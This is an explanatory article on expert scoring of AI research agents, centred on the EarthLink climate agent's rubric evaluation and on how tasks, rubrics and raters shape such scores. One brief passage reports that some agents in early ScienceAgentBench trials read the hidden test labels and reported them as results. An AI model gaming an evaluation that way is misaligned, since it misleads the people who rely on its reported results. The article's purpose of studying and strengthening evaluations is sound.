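# How experts score AI research agents on plans, code and figures

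## What the experts score: a full example from climate science

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools and data to carry out several steps of a scientific analysis. A user types a question in ordinary language, and the agent returns a plan, working code, figures and usually a written report. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a September 2026 meeting on climate research where speakers discussed agents of this kind, which draft an analysis, run their own code and revise the results with little supervision.

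In expert scoring, the organisers of an evaluation collect a set of tasks, run the agent on each one and give the outputs to expert raters, who are specialists in the field the task comes from. The raters use a rubric, a set of written criteria that the organisers fix before anyone scores an output. Many rubrics use an anchored scale, often from 1 to 5, with a written description of what each score means, so that one rater's 4 stands for roughly the same quality as another's. Each aspect of the work that gets its own score is called a dimension. The organisers average the scores over raters and dimensions to get a composite score for the task. They may also set a practical-utility threshold, the composite score at or above which they count an output as useful to a working scientist. The headline result is then the number of tasks that reached the threshold.

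The evaluation of EarthLink, a climate-science agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions, followed this procedure from start to finish. In *EarthLink* (July 2025), Guo, Wang and colleagues ran the agent on 36 tasks and had climate scientists score the plan, code and figures. EarthLink reached 4 out of 5 points, the level its developers considered useful in practice, on 16 of the tasks.

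### What one run leaves behind

EarthLink works mainly with the output of climate models, programs that simulate the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land. Research groups around the world run their models through the same experiments and pool the results. The pool called CMIP6 (the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project) covers more than a hundred models and fills petabytes of storage. To use it, researchers have to find the right files, convert the data to a common grid, compute a statistic and plot it. Guo and colleagues set out to automate this slow manual work.

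An artefact is anything the agent leaves behind that a person can inspect. Raters can score only artefacts because they can't see the computation inside the language model. According to the project's public code repository, OpenEarthLab's *EarthLink*, a single EarthLink run produces a folder of artefacts containing the user's request, the experiment plan, the analysis scripts, the processed data, the figures, a written interpretation of the figures, a log of the run and a record of how long it took. The folder also contains a "recipe", a file of instructions for ESMValTool, the open-source package that loads and prepares the climate data.

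The supplement to *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*, the early-2026 revision of the EarthLink paper, describes one run at length. The request was to evaluate how well 21 named climate models simulate monthly precipitation between 1985 and 2014, produce time series of the annual mean and the seasonal cycle "in different regions", and rank the models in a form that could go into a bar chart. The models were to be compared with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a forecasting model.

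EarthLink turned these few lines into a long plan. It chose eleven regions, ranging from the whole globe to the Amazon and the Sahel. It converted the models' native units into millimetres per day, moved every dataset to a one-degree grid, and chose measures of error, including the bias in the annual mean and the match between the simulated and reference seasonal cycles. It then used a formula to combine these measures into one skill score per model. The scripts ran, and the findings in the agent's summary included a dry bias of 13 to 16 percent over the Amazon and a ranking that placed a model called E3SM-2-0 in the top three.

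EarthLink itself chose the eleven regions, the error measures and the formula that combined them, since the user had not specified any of these. A different but equally defensible formula could have ranked a different model first, so there is no single correct ranking to check this one against.

### Why a program often cannot grade it

The difficulty is clearest in plans, because two competent plans for the same question can differ at many points. The revised EarthLink drafts five candidate plans for each request and then merges them. The supplement reproduces parts of two plans it drafted for a task on El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The warming is strongest in the eastern Pacific during some El Niño events and in the central Pacific during others. The user asked how well the CMIP6 models reproduce the two types.

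Candidate plan 1 counted a winter as an El Niño if the average sea-surface temperature in a standard patch of the Pacific from December to February was at least 0.5 °C above normal. It then classified the event as eastern or central only if the eastern and central patches differed by at least 0.5 °C, and set the remaining events aside as mixed. Candidate plan 2 used a stricter definition of an event, requiring the warmth to last for five overlapping three-month seasons in a row, but a looser rule for the type, requiring a difference of only 0.1 °C. It also removed the long-term warming trend from the data first, which plan 1 did not do.

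So an event with a difference of 0.3 °C between the patches is an eastern El Niño under one plan and a mixed case under the other. The EarthLink team judged that neither plan was best as it stood. Plan 1 had the better cut-off between types and the better ranking formula, while plan 2 had the sounder definition of an event and removed the trend, which was necessary. The merged plan combined these parts. The developers were assessing their own system, but the problem does call for an expert's assessment. A program that compared either plan with a reference plan would find every difference but could not identify which ones matter. A climate scientist can see that leaving the warming trend in the data is a mistake, and that the exact cut-off is closer to a matter of judgement.

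Figures also have no single right answer. In the same supplement, the EarthLink team shows two of the agent's figures before and after automatic revision. Before revision, one was a set of maps whose colour scale ran from −80 to 80 watts per square metre although nearly all the values were negative, so half the colours went mostly unused and detail was hard to see. The other was a chart of model performance with no colour bar, so readers couldn't tell what the colours meant. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with a reference image would count both figures as different, but it would also count a good figure as different if it used another map projection. An expert who regularly reads such figures can tell that the maps are only harder to read, while the chart can't be interpreted.

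Software catches some faults well. In the revised system, a checking agent looks for empty files and for arrays that contain no valid numbers, and sends the script back if it finds any. Guo and colleagues call the harder cases "plausibly wrong": the code runs without an error and the output looks normal, but the science is incorrect because the agent misread a subtle point in the request. To notice this kind of fault, a person has to know roughly what the answer should look like and what the request meant.

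Expert scoring has three main alternatives. Automatic tests compare an output with a known or verifiable result, so they suit tasks that have one. The 2026 science edition of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that draws its tasks from practising scientists' real workflows, aims for this kind of verifiable evidence. In a preference vote, people pick the better of two outputs. The votes produce a ranking of systems but don't show whether even the winner is good enough to use. A model judge is a language model that applies the rubric in place of a human rater. It is quick, but its scores are of little use until someone has compared them with experts' scores.

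### The agent and its 36 tasks

The version of EarthLink that the raters scored in 2025 used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. It worked in three stages. For planning, the system searched a library for earlier plans that resembled the new request, looked up definitions and methods on the web, checked which datasets were available, and drafted several plans, which another agent combined into one. For the analysis, one agent prepared the data and another wrote the scripts, drawing on a library of templates. If a script failed, the coding agent received the error message and tried again. Two more agents checked the output, one for scientific accuracy and one for the look of the figures, and could send the work back for revision. In the last stage, language models with image input described each figure and assembled the descriptions into a report.

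Guo and colleagues sorted their tasks into five levels of difficulty. The lowest level, simple statistical analysis, holds 23 of the 36 tasks. A typical one compares the average and variability of sea ice in many models with observations for 1985 to 2014. The 23 tasks repeat five basic questions for different variables. Seven tasks cover averages and variability, five cover annual means and seasonal cycles, six cover changes over time, three cover particular regions and two cover differences between observational datasets. Precipitation comes up four times. An agent that can analyze trends in surface temperature can probably do the same for wind, so the 36 tasks test fewer separate abilities than their number suggests.

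Six tasks belong to mechanistic diagnosis, where the agent has to know some physics to pick the right simulations. Two of these ask for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The agent chooses its own method in one task and is given a method in the other, such as Gregory regression, which starts from a simulation in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples. The planet then takes in more energy than it gives off, and it warms until the two balance. The method plots each year's energy imbalance against the warming so far, fits a straight line and extends it to zero imbalance. It then halves the warming at that point, because the definition refers to a doubling.

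EarthLink picked the correct simulations and arrived at sensitivities within the range of the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When the team told it not to use regression, it estimated the sensitivity directly from the warming late in the run, when the simulated climate had nearly settled. The result was less accurate. Guo and colleagues took the attempt as a sign of human-like physical intuition, which is a generous reading of a familiar shortcut. A program can check whether a sensitivity falls within a published range, but a rater has to judge how much credit a cruder method deserves when the user has ruled out the better one.

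Another six tasks fall under complex scientific reasoning. The agent had to classify El Niño events with two different published methods, identify El Niño's cycles with wavelet analysis (a technique that picks out cycles whose strength varies over time), and work out how much greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural factors each contributed to global warming between 1901 and 2015. The remaining tasks concern the large overturning current in the Atlantic and a heat budget.

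Only one task is semi-open. It asks for a projection of temperature trends in Africa over the next 20 years, with the uncertainty narrowed by "emergent constraints". These are relationships, found across many models, between something scientists can observe today and the change each model projects. The observation then makes some projections more credible than others. No task reaches the fifth level, fully open problems, where an agent would read the literature, come up with its own idea and design the study without guidance. Guo and colleagues describe that level as an aspiration for later systems. The count of 16 therefore provides almost no evidence about open-ended research.

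### Three dimensions and a five-point scale

Raters gave every task separate scores for the plan, the code and the results. The results score is called "Result Synthesis and Visualization" in full, and it covers the explanatory text as well as the figures, although Guo and colleagues mostly shorten the name to visualization. The scale runs from 5 down to "1 point and below", with a description for each step. The upper three steps matter most for the outcome because the threshold lies among them.

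| Score | Plan | Code | Figures and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Complete, rigorous and feasible. Every step serves the goal, with no errors and nothing superfluous. | Uses the right data and tools, follows the plan and runs with little or no debugging. | Text and figures agree. Axes, units and annotations are correct, and the whole is fit for a report or a publication. |
| 4 | Sound structure and a clear breakdown of the task. Some steps are redundant or inefficient but do not affect the outcome. | Completes the whole task with correct final results, after more debugging. | Content is correct. Small blemishes, such as mismatched colours or a missing label, do not get in the way of understanding. |
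| 3 | The main tools or steps are right, but the reasons for choosing them are thin, which may weaken rigour or make the work hard to repeat. | Produces reasonable intermediate data but completes only part of the task. | Text and figures broadly agree, but the figures contain obvious errors in axis labels, plotted range or units. |

Lower on the scale, a plan scores 2 if it names suitable data but gives no workable procedure for analysing them. Code scores 1 if it cannot load the data or does not run.

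Work that scores 4 is generally correct, while a scientist would have to repair work that scores 3. The faults at 4 points are wasted steps, extra rounds of debugging or an ugly font. At 3 points, part of the analysis is missing or a unit on an axis is wrong. This distinction is less clear for plans, since a plan can drop to 3 just for not explaining its choices, even when they are good.

The descriptions in some columns also require more judgment than those in others. A rater can confirm a missing axis label in seconds, but deciding whether every step of a plan is "closely tied to objectives" takes longer, and two competent raters may well disagree.

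### The result: 16 tasks out of 36

According to the methods section, three experts independently scored each task on three dimensions, giving nine scores per task. Guo and colleagues averaged the experts' scores. EarthLink reached 4 out of 5, the level that the team compared to the work of a junior researcher, on 16 of the 36 tasks (44 percent). The paper also sorts composite scores into named bands, which do not quite match this threshold.

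Planning scored highest of the three dimensions, followed by code and then figures. The figures' last place fits the team's own impression. The team describes EarthLink's plots as looking somewhat crude, but insists that users can still check an idea quickly with them.

The order calls for some caution because each dimension has its own scoring descriptions, and nobody has shown that a 4 for a plan is as hard to earn as a 4 for a figure. EarthLink may really plan better than it plots, or flaws in a plan may be harder to spot than flaws in a figure, in which case plans would get higher marks for work of the same quality. In the text, Guo and colleagues give the order without the averages, so a reader can't tell from it whether the gaps are large or small.

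They also do not state in the text how the 16 successes divide among the levels. Since 23 tasks are simple statistics, EarthLink could have reached 16 without passing any of the 13 harder tasks, or by passing all 13 and only three of the simple ones. In either case, a scientist who wants help with routine comparisons would draw the opposite conclusion from one who wants help with the physics of El Niño.

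### Five raters or three, and no baseline

Guo and colleagues write in the results section that five independent climate scientists scored the outputs, but in the methods section that three experts evaluated each task. Most likely, three raters from a pool of five scored each task, which would be a normal way to share the work, but they do not state this. If so, different tasks had different judges, and a task scored by the two strictest raters had a poorer chance of reaching 4 than one scored by the two most lenient. Three raters per task would give 324 individual scores in total, and five would give 540.

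Guo and colleagues also report no agreement statistic, which measures how closely the raters' scores match. An average of 4 for code can come from three raters who all gave a 4, or from scores of 5, 5 and 2. By the wording of the rubric, the second case would mean that two specialists saw nearly flawless code while the third saw output with logical errors that could not support any further analysis. Only an agreement statistic would show whether such splits were common.

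A human baseline would help to show how good a score of 4 out of 5 is. People would do the same tasks, and the same raters would score their work with the same rubric, ideally without knowing whose work was whose. EarthLink's 16 passes would look impressive if doctoral students averaged 3.7 on these tasks, but modest if they averaged 4.8. The 2025 evaluation has no such baseline, so the likeness to a junior researcher comes only from how the team described the threshold. The closest it comes to a human comparison is for a single script, in which EarthLink implemented a method for narrowing climate projections. Guo and colleagues compared the script with a human expert's code and found that the two matched closely.

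The evaluation does not include a rival AI system either. *ClimateAgent*, which describes a later climate agent, does make that comparison. On 85 tasks about heat waves, drought, tropical cyclones and similar subjects, its agent scored 8.32 for report quality, against 6.27 for the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 3.26 for a GPT-5 baseline. These scores show what an agent adds to a bare language model, but they cannot replace a human baseline, since all three systems might still be far below, or above, what a trained person would produce.

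EarthLink lets a scientist review and correct the plan before any code is written. Guo and colleagues encourage users to do this, but they do not say whether anyone did so during the evaluation. If someone did, the high marks for planning partly reflect that person's corrections. They also do not mention repeating any runs. EarthLink generates its candidate plans partly at random, so the same request can proceed differently a second time, and a task that passed once might fail on the next attempt, or the reverse.

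### The 2026 revision

By early 2026 the team had rebuilt the system and revised the paper. According to the supplement to *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*, GPT-5 now runs every module. The coding agent can go through up to 30 rounds of debugging before the system abandons the attempt and starts over. If the second attempt also fails, the task counts as a failure. The system can check numerical results for up to ten rounds and revise figures for up to five. The data library has grown from about 1.5 petabytes to more than 5.

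The abstract of *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change* reports more than 900 expert scores and performance comparable to that of junior scientists on core research tasks, such as diagnosing the biases of climate models and projecting future climate. Nine hundred is nearly three times the 324 scores that three raters per task would have produced in 2025. The increase could come from more raters for each task, more tasks, or several systems scored side by side, and the total alone doesn't show which. More raters would make each task's average steadier, more tasks would broaden the evidence, and scoring several systems would supply a comparison that the first evaluation lacked.

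The revised work also includes an open-ended problem, a type of task missing from the 2025 list. The team asked EarthLink to find early signs of the Atlantic Niño, a warming of the tropical Atlantic that resembles El Niño. The agent identified previously unrecognised drivers and proposed a physical mechanism to explain them. The supplement also covers attempts to reproduce three published studies, including one on La Niña events (the cold counterpart of El Niño) that occur in consecutive years. Reproduction differs from scoring with a rubric because the published result can serve as something like an answer key.

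The count of 16 out of 36 and the 900 scores therefore come from two different systems. The count is for an agent on GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which its developers replaced within months, so it isn't a measure of EarthLink's present level. Nor does the later comparison with junior scientists explain what the earlier 16 passes meant.

The Shanghai laboratory has since started a larger project. 高 (2026), in *地球系统智能科研平台“ZHU·GE（诸葛）”推出*, reported for *China Science Daily* that the laboratory and the China Meteorological Administration launched the research platform ZHU·GE on 23 November 2026. It too takes a research goal in ordinary language, plans the work, writes the programs, runs the experiments and revises its approach in response to the results. It draws on about 10 petabytes of public data, an initial petabyte from the weather service, about two million literature records and more than 5,000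 code tools. The report contains no expert scores. The developers plan to extend the platform to all of the weather service's research and operational units and open it to universities and institutes in a national alliance.

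## Choosing the tasks and writing the rubric

EarthLink's developers chose 36 tasks and a five-point rubric before the climate scientists scored anything. With different tasks or a different rubric, the same agent could have received far more or far fewer than 16 passes.

### Where the tasks come from

The simplest way to get tasks is to write them yourself, as Guo and colleagues did. They could plan the tasks to cover their field, from sea ice to El Niño. But developers who write their own tasks know what their system does well, and an outsider can't tell how much that knowledge influenced the list.

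Other groups take their tasks from published papers. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that write data-analysis programs. Nine graduate students searched papers in four disciplines, including bioinformatics and psychology, for openly licensed code and data, and turned what they found into 110 candidate tasks. Nine specialists then judged whether the tasks were realistic and whether the instructions read as if someone in the field had written them. In response, the team rewrote 41 instructions and dropped three tasks as unrepresentative. It also dropped five that ran too long, were hard to set up or gave results that nobody could reproduce, which left 102 tasks from 44 papers.

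A language model may have seen the answer to a published task during training. Chen and colleagues therefore removed five random data points from each test set where they could, so that a program reproduced from memory would give results that didn't fit the changed set. They also hid the correct test labels, because some agents in early trials had read the labels and reported them.

Even after this checking, the 102-task set had defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which used language models to audit agent benchmarks, lists 12 that the benchmark's authors confirmed. The audit also covered 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, where all five auditing models reported incomplete instructions more often than any other problem. Incomplete instructions matter a good deal in expert scoring because a rater may mark an agent down for failing to guess a missing detail, such as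 the period to analyse.

Practical limits also shape the choice of tasks. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. They excluded papers that needed several linked computers, new data from human participants or a closed commercial model. They then wrote to 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help. These limits are sensible, but they mean the score covers only papers that one machine can handle and whose authors agreed to help.

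*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids published answers by using 15 unpublished ideas for follow-up studies, collected from ten scientists, most of whom have ties to US national laboratories. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its results fail. Neither the agents nor the raters can look up the answers to such problems, so the scoring depends entirely on the rubric.

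### How the mix of easy and hard tasks changes the result

Simple statistics make up 64 percent of EarthLink's tasks. The invented pass rates below show how that share can affect the overall pass rate. The second mix has the same number of tasks, but only a third are simple.

| Level | Tasks, EarthLink's mix | Tasks, even mix | Agent A passes | Agent B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics | 23 | 12 | 60% | 50% |
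| Mechanistic diagnosis | 6 | 12 | 30% | 40% |
| Complex or semi-open | 7 | 12 | 10% | 30% |
| **Expected result, EarthLink's mix** | | | **45%** | **44%** |
| **Expected result, even mix** | | | **33%** | **40%** |

Agent A scores twelve points lower on the second mix of tasks than on the first, even though it hasn't become worse at any kind of task. It is level with Agent B on the first mix and clearly behind on the second.

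Neither mix is correct, but a pass rate for each level helps every reader, because they can then weight the levels to suit their own work. Each level needs enough tasks for this to be useful. In a level with six tasks, a single task moves the pass rate by 17 points, and in a level with one task, the pass rate can only be 0 or 100 percent.

Difficulty may also need more than one scale. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports. It labelled each of its 101 prompts by how many topics the prompt spans, how many reasoning steps depend on one another, and how much the user leaves unspecified. Scores fell steadily as the number of dependent steps increased, and less steeply as the number of topics increased. EarthLink's levels combine these kinds of difficulty, so a drop in scores from one level to the next wouldn't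 show which kind caused it.

### A scale, a list or a tree

EarthLink's anchored scale bundles several conditions into each level. The top level for figures and text, for instance, could be written as five yes/no items instead:

1. Does every statement in the text about a figure match what the figure shows?
2. Does every axis have a correct label and unit?
3. Do the plotted range and colour scale suit the values in the data?
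4. Does each figure include the legend or colour bar that a reader needs?
5. Do the figures support the conclusion that the text draws from them?

The main advantage of yes/no items is that they record why work lost points. If a rater gives a figure a 4 on a scale, nobody can tell what was wrong with it, whereas a "no" on item 2 shows that the problem is the axis. Raters who disagree can find the item they disagree on, and developers can count how often each item fails and fix the most common fault first. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports that Mallinar and colleagues significantly improved agreement between raters by breaking rating scales into yes/no criteria. The survey's largest example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians.

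The two faulty EarthLink figures described earlier illustrate the loss. The maps with a badly chosen colour range fail item 3 and the chart without a colour bar fails item 4, so each scores four out of five, although an expert would consider the chart's fault far worse. The list also leaves out the top level's "fit for publication", which is a judgement of the figure as a whole, so a figure could pass all five items and still be unpublishable.

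Yes/no items still require judgement. *Autorubric* (2026) tested model judges on 931 yes/no criteria for questions about AI research. The judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14 to 15 percent of those about listing things or going into depth. Item 5 above calls for critical analysis.

A rubric can keep a scale and make its boundaries observable. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long office tasks, began with eight scales written by a language model, which ran from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Experts then replaced them with four scales on which a visible fact separates one score from the next, such as whether the agent created a certain file before it built the components that use it. *LH-Bench* credits the observable boundaries with making scores less ambiguous. But the writer and the number of scales changed at the same time, so the comparison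 doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries.

Weights are the usual remedy for a list that treats all faults alike, and a tree is an orderly way to assign them. Starace and colleagues start with one broad requirement, that the agent has reproduced the paper. They split it into parts, and split those again, until an expert who knows the paper could check each end point, or leaf, in under 15 minutes. Every leaf is pass or fail. The score of any branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

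branch score = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

In a hypothetical tree for the El Niño task, the analysis branch has weight 3 and the figures branch has weight 1. The analysis branch has three leaves: the agent loaded the right data (weight 1, pass), removed the long-term warming trend (weight 2, fail) and applied a sound definition of an event (weight 1, pass). This branch scores 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. The figures branch has two leaves and both pass, so it scores 1. The whole task scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) ÷ 4, or 62.5 percent. Counting all five leaves equally would have given 80 percent and made the failure to remove the trend look minor.

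The 20 rubric trees in PaperBench have 8,316 leaves in total, with 1,963 for one paper and 69 for another. PaperBench scores each paper separately and averages the 20 scores. If it pooled all the leaves instead, one paper would determine nearly a quarter of the result.

Scores also depend on what the leaves check. Some check whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper. OpenAI's model o1 scored 43.4 percent on the leaves about code alone but 24.4 percent on the full rubric, which suggests that a rubric that rewards code for looking right can overstate how well an agent did. The best agent in the main experiment, in early 2025, averaged 21.0 percent, though models have improved greatly since then. On three of the papers, the best attempts by people with or working towards a doctorate in machine learning reached 41.4 percent after 48 hours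 of work.

### Who writes the criteria

Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o draft a rubric for each task, and an expert then revised the draft. This method was new in 2024 and has since become common. The rubrics gave points for milestones in five stages, from loading the data to saving the output. Two raters marked each item as met or unmet for 102 programs from the best agent, without seeing whether the programs had produced correct results.

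The ratings separated good programs from bad ones. Nearly every successful program got full marks for loading its data, while a quarter of the failed ones scored below 50 out of 100 at that stage. But some successful programs didn't get points they deserved. Each rubric came from a single reference program. If that program used a neural network and the agent used a random forest, another standard method that can work just as well, a rater could easily miss that the two were equivalent. Raters also differed over colours, scales and labels in figures.

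Starace and colleagues relied much more on people. Two research engineers drafted each rubric, their colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the original paper's authors checked it under a formal agreement. This took weeks per paper. Even so, the team says many other rubrics for the same papers would have been equally valid. The weights reflect what the authors thought mattered most, and other authors might have chosen differently.

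Sharma and colleagues used no language models to write their rubrics. For each prompt, one person proposed the criteria, a second went back and forth with the first until both were satisfied, and a third did a final independent review. This produced 2,593 criteria, and the whole benchmark took over 2,800 hours of human work, or about 28 hours per prompt. They call the writers experts, meaning people with a strong scientific or technical background who are good at designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they knew but were not necessarily specialists in them. That may be enough for a question about retirement savings, but a rubric for ocean heat content needs an oceanographer.

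Each criterion in the rubric has a weight from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted ±4 or ±5 are mandatory, and those with negative weights describe errors. A grader marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied (half credit) or not satisfied. The score is the sum of the weights earned divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric might have three positive criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and one error with weight −4. A report that meets the first criterion, partly meets the second, misses the third and commits the error gets (5 + 1.5 − 4) ÷ 10, or 25 percent. If the grader can answer only yes or no, the partly met criterion earns nothing and the report gets 10 percent.

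Sharma and colleagues tried both three-way and yes/no grading on reports from three commercial agents. The agents ranked in the same order either way, with Google's first at 67.7 percent under three-way grading and 61.5 percent under yes/no. Model judges agreed with human graders more on yes/no verdicts, scoring 0.72 to 0.76 on an agreement measure that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 on three-way verdicts. The team concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. It probably does, but part of the gap arises because two graders match by chance less often when they have three answers to choose from.

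Adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement by a few points. But when a language model expanded and rephrased the criteria, agreement on the reports from Google's agent fell from 0.76 to 0.56, probably because the longer wording changed their meaning. *RubricRAG* (2026) improved model-written rubrics by showing the model human-written ones for similar questions, but they were still worse than rubrics written by people. So a model's draft can save time, but an expert has to check it line by line.

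### Testing a rubric before relying on it

Trial scores are enough to check whether a rubric's criteria overlap too much. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts on five reasoning criteria and found correlations between pairs of criteria from 0.45 to 0.74, where 1 would mean that two criteria always move in step. Two criteria correlated at 0.74 overlap a lot but each still adds something, whereas at 0.95 the rubric would in effect count one quality twice. The paper also checked that no single criterion decided the total, since the others would then add little to the score.

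Lee and colleagues directly tested whether the criteria capture what experts care about, which such checks can't show. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and stated the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned the answers into a task description and two rubrics, one for the scientific conditions and one for integrity, which covers faults such as numbers that don't match the logs. The scientists then corrected the drafts, making 112 edits in all. One draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the final version required it on at least four. Another draft could have failed a well-motivated paper because it accepted only one narrow literature as grounds for a new method, and the scientist widened it to physics, chemistry and applied mathematics.

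The tasks were chosen and the rubrics written before the scientists had seen any AI-written paper. Nine agents then wrote 15 papers each, and a model judge, GPT-6 Astra, applied the rubrics. None of the 135 papers met every condition, although the best agent passed 84 percent of the items about the science. 114 papers failed the integrity rubric, most often because the paper and its code didn't match.

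In the test, each original paper's author read three of the AI-written follow-ups without knowing which agent had produced each one. The author judged whether each follow-up achieved the goal, what its major weaknesses would be in peer review, and whether it came near the scientific standard of the original. Lee and colleagues split these answers into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they checked whether any rubric item covered it and, if so, whether the model judge had reached the same verdict.

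| Question to the scientist | Criticisms covered by the rubric | Same verdict, where covered | Covered with the same verdict, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it achieve the goal? | 100% | 100% | 41 of 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 97% | 80% | 104 of 133 |
| Is it near the original's standard? | 89% | 69% | 35 of 73 |

The percentages are averages over papers, and the last column pools all the criticisms. The pooled results are worse because the rubrics missed a larger share of the criticisms on the papers that received the most. On scientific merit, the rubrics and the judge together caught fewer than half of the scientists' criticisms.

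Some of the missing points seem hard to write as rubric items. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it had motivated the new method. The rubric had two items on this, and the judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with many earlier ones. The scientist agreed that the comparisons were there, but the paper did not use them to argue for its own design.

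The perfect result on the first question partly shows that the scientists were consistent with themselves, because those who judged whether a paper had met its goal had also set the conditions for meeting it. The test also counts criticisms, and a judge that failed every paper on every item would match most of them. The test is good evidence that the rubrics detect bad papers, but much weaker evidence that they would identify a good one, since no paper succeeded.

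Lee and colleagues took their criteria from what a scientist said a new study should achieve. Many rubrics instead come from one finished example, such as the reference programs of 2024. That is reasonable when the task is to replicate a particular paper, but risky when a question has several good answers. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *RubricAtlas*, using 3,079 Chinese financial research reports. They sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and identified the questions analysts keep asking within each type. This gave 921 questions with 8,160 yes/no checks. Ten agents then wrote their own reports, and model judges scored them.

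They first checked that the scores respond to content. When they deleted every passage that answered a given question, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while scores on unrelated questions barely changed. Padding reports with 40 percent irrelevant text did not detectably raise scores, though with only 30 reports the test could have missed an effect of up to about three points. Any team with a draft rubric could run the same two checks on a few outputs.

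The team then tested how scores change when the criteria come from a single report. A typical report addressed only 54 percent of the questions for its type. Each agent task was based on one report, so the team rescored the agents on only the questions that report addressed. Scores rose by 10.5 points on average. To check whether a shorter rubric alone could explain the rise, the team also rescored the agents on the same number of randomly chosen questions, and scores rose by only 1.2 points.

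Part of the remaining difference arises because single reports tend to cover the common questions, which agents handle better. In a second control, random sets with the same share of common questions raised scores by 5.6 points on average and by at most 8.6 in 200 draws. The rest may arise because a request based on a report leads agents towards the analyses in that report.

The ranking of the ten agents also changed. Scoring with only the source report's questions swapped the order of 9 of the 45 pairs of agents compared with the full rubric (Kendall correlation 0.60). The same number of randomly chosen questions swapped about 4 pairs (0.81). When the random sets also matched the source report's share of common questions, about 6 pairs swapped on average, and some sets changed the ranking as much as the source report's questions did. The inflated scores are therefore firmly tied to the choice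 of source, but the changes in ranking may be due more to which kinds of question were kept.

Coverage rose quickly with the number of source reports. Questions from three randomly chosen reports covered 79 percent of the full set, and questions from ten covered 96 percent and almost restored the original ranking. Wang and colleagues obtained these numbers by trimming a finished rubric, not by writing new ones from one, three or ten reports. The numbers also come from financial analysis, where reports follow strong conventions. EarthLink's rubric has the opposite problem of being too general, with one table for all 36 tasks. It doesn't favour any particular reference analysis, but it also doesn't mention trend removal for the El Niño task or the right simulations for climate sensitivity, so raters have to know those requirements themselves.

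## Choosing the raters and keeping them independent

EarthLink's general rubric leaves much of the climate science to the raters' judgment, so the count of 16 passes depends heavily on who they were. Guo and colleagues describe the raters in the text only as independent climate scientists or independent domain experts.

### What "independent domain expert" has to mean

An independent rater did not build the agent, does not work with the people who did and gains nothing from a high score. The EarthLink paper has authors at the Institute of Atmospheric Physics and the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences, so the team included climate researchers, and the text doesn't rule out that some of them scored outputs. EarthLink can also store scripts that experts have approved and reuse them as templates. An expert who approved a script during development and later scores a new one built from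 it is partly marking their own work.

Raters should also be independent of each other, with each one scoring alone before seeing anyone else's scores. Averaging helps because one rater's harshness can offset another's leniency. If three raters talk first and settle on a 4, their average holds little more information than a single score. They can still discuss disagreements, such as a 5 and a 2, after scoring, as long as the organisers keep the original scores. Guo and colleagues write that reviewers evaluated each task independently, which probably means independently of each other.

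A climate scientist is not necessarily an expert in the task being scored. EarthLink's tasks range from sea ice to the Atlantic overturning circulation, and few climate scientists have worked on all of these topics. A sea-ice specialist can see that a map lacks a colour bar, but may not notice that an El Niño analysis failed to remove the warming trend. For some tasks, a more useful qualification is experience with the same kind of analysis and the same kind of data.

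These requirements often conflict. In a small specialty, the people who know most about a task may be the same people who designed it.

### The superconductivity panel

High-temperature superconductors are materials that carry current without resistance at much warmer temperatures than physicists once thought possible. The best-known family, the cuprates, has produced four decades of partly contradictory experiments. Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, tested whether AI systems could answer questions about this literature as an expert would. (The lead author is Haoyu Guo of Cornell, not EarthLink's Zijie Guo.)

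Twelve experts wrote 67 questions with answers and the rubric. Of the six systems that answered the questions, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini searched the web, while Google's NotebookLM and a custom system worked from a library of 1,726 experimental papers. For a question about one theory of the cuprates, the experts listed ten lines of evidence that a full answer should mention, and even the best systems covered only a few.

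The experts graded the answers without seeing the systems' names. Nine of them each took some of the questions and graded the text as good (2), ok (1) or bad (0) for balance, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence. Two experts graded the relevance of the images. The team kept a grade only if the same expert had graded that aspect of that question for every system compared, so a strict expert lowered every system's scores equally and couldn't change their order. NotebookLM did best on balance, completeness and evidence.

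The raters were extremely well qualified, but they were also co-authors who had written the questions. Other co-authors worked at Google, which makes NotebookLM. Hiding the systems' names was the main protection against favouritism, but it worked only partially because just two of the systems regularly returned images. A grader who saw a figure from a journal article could have guessed that the custom system had supplied it.

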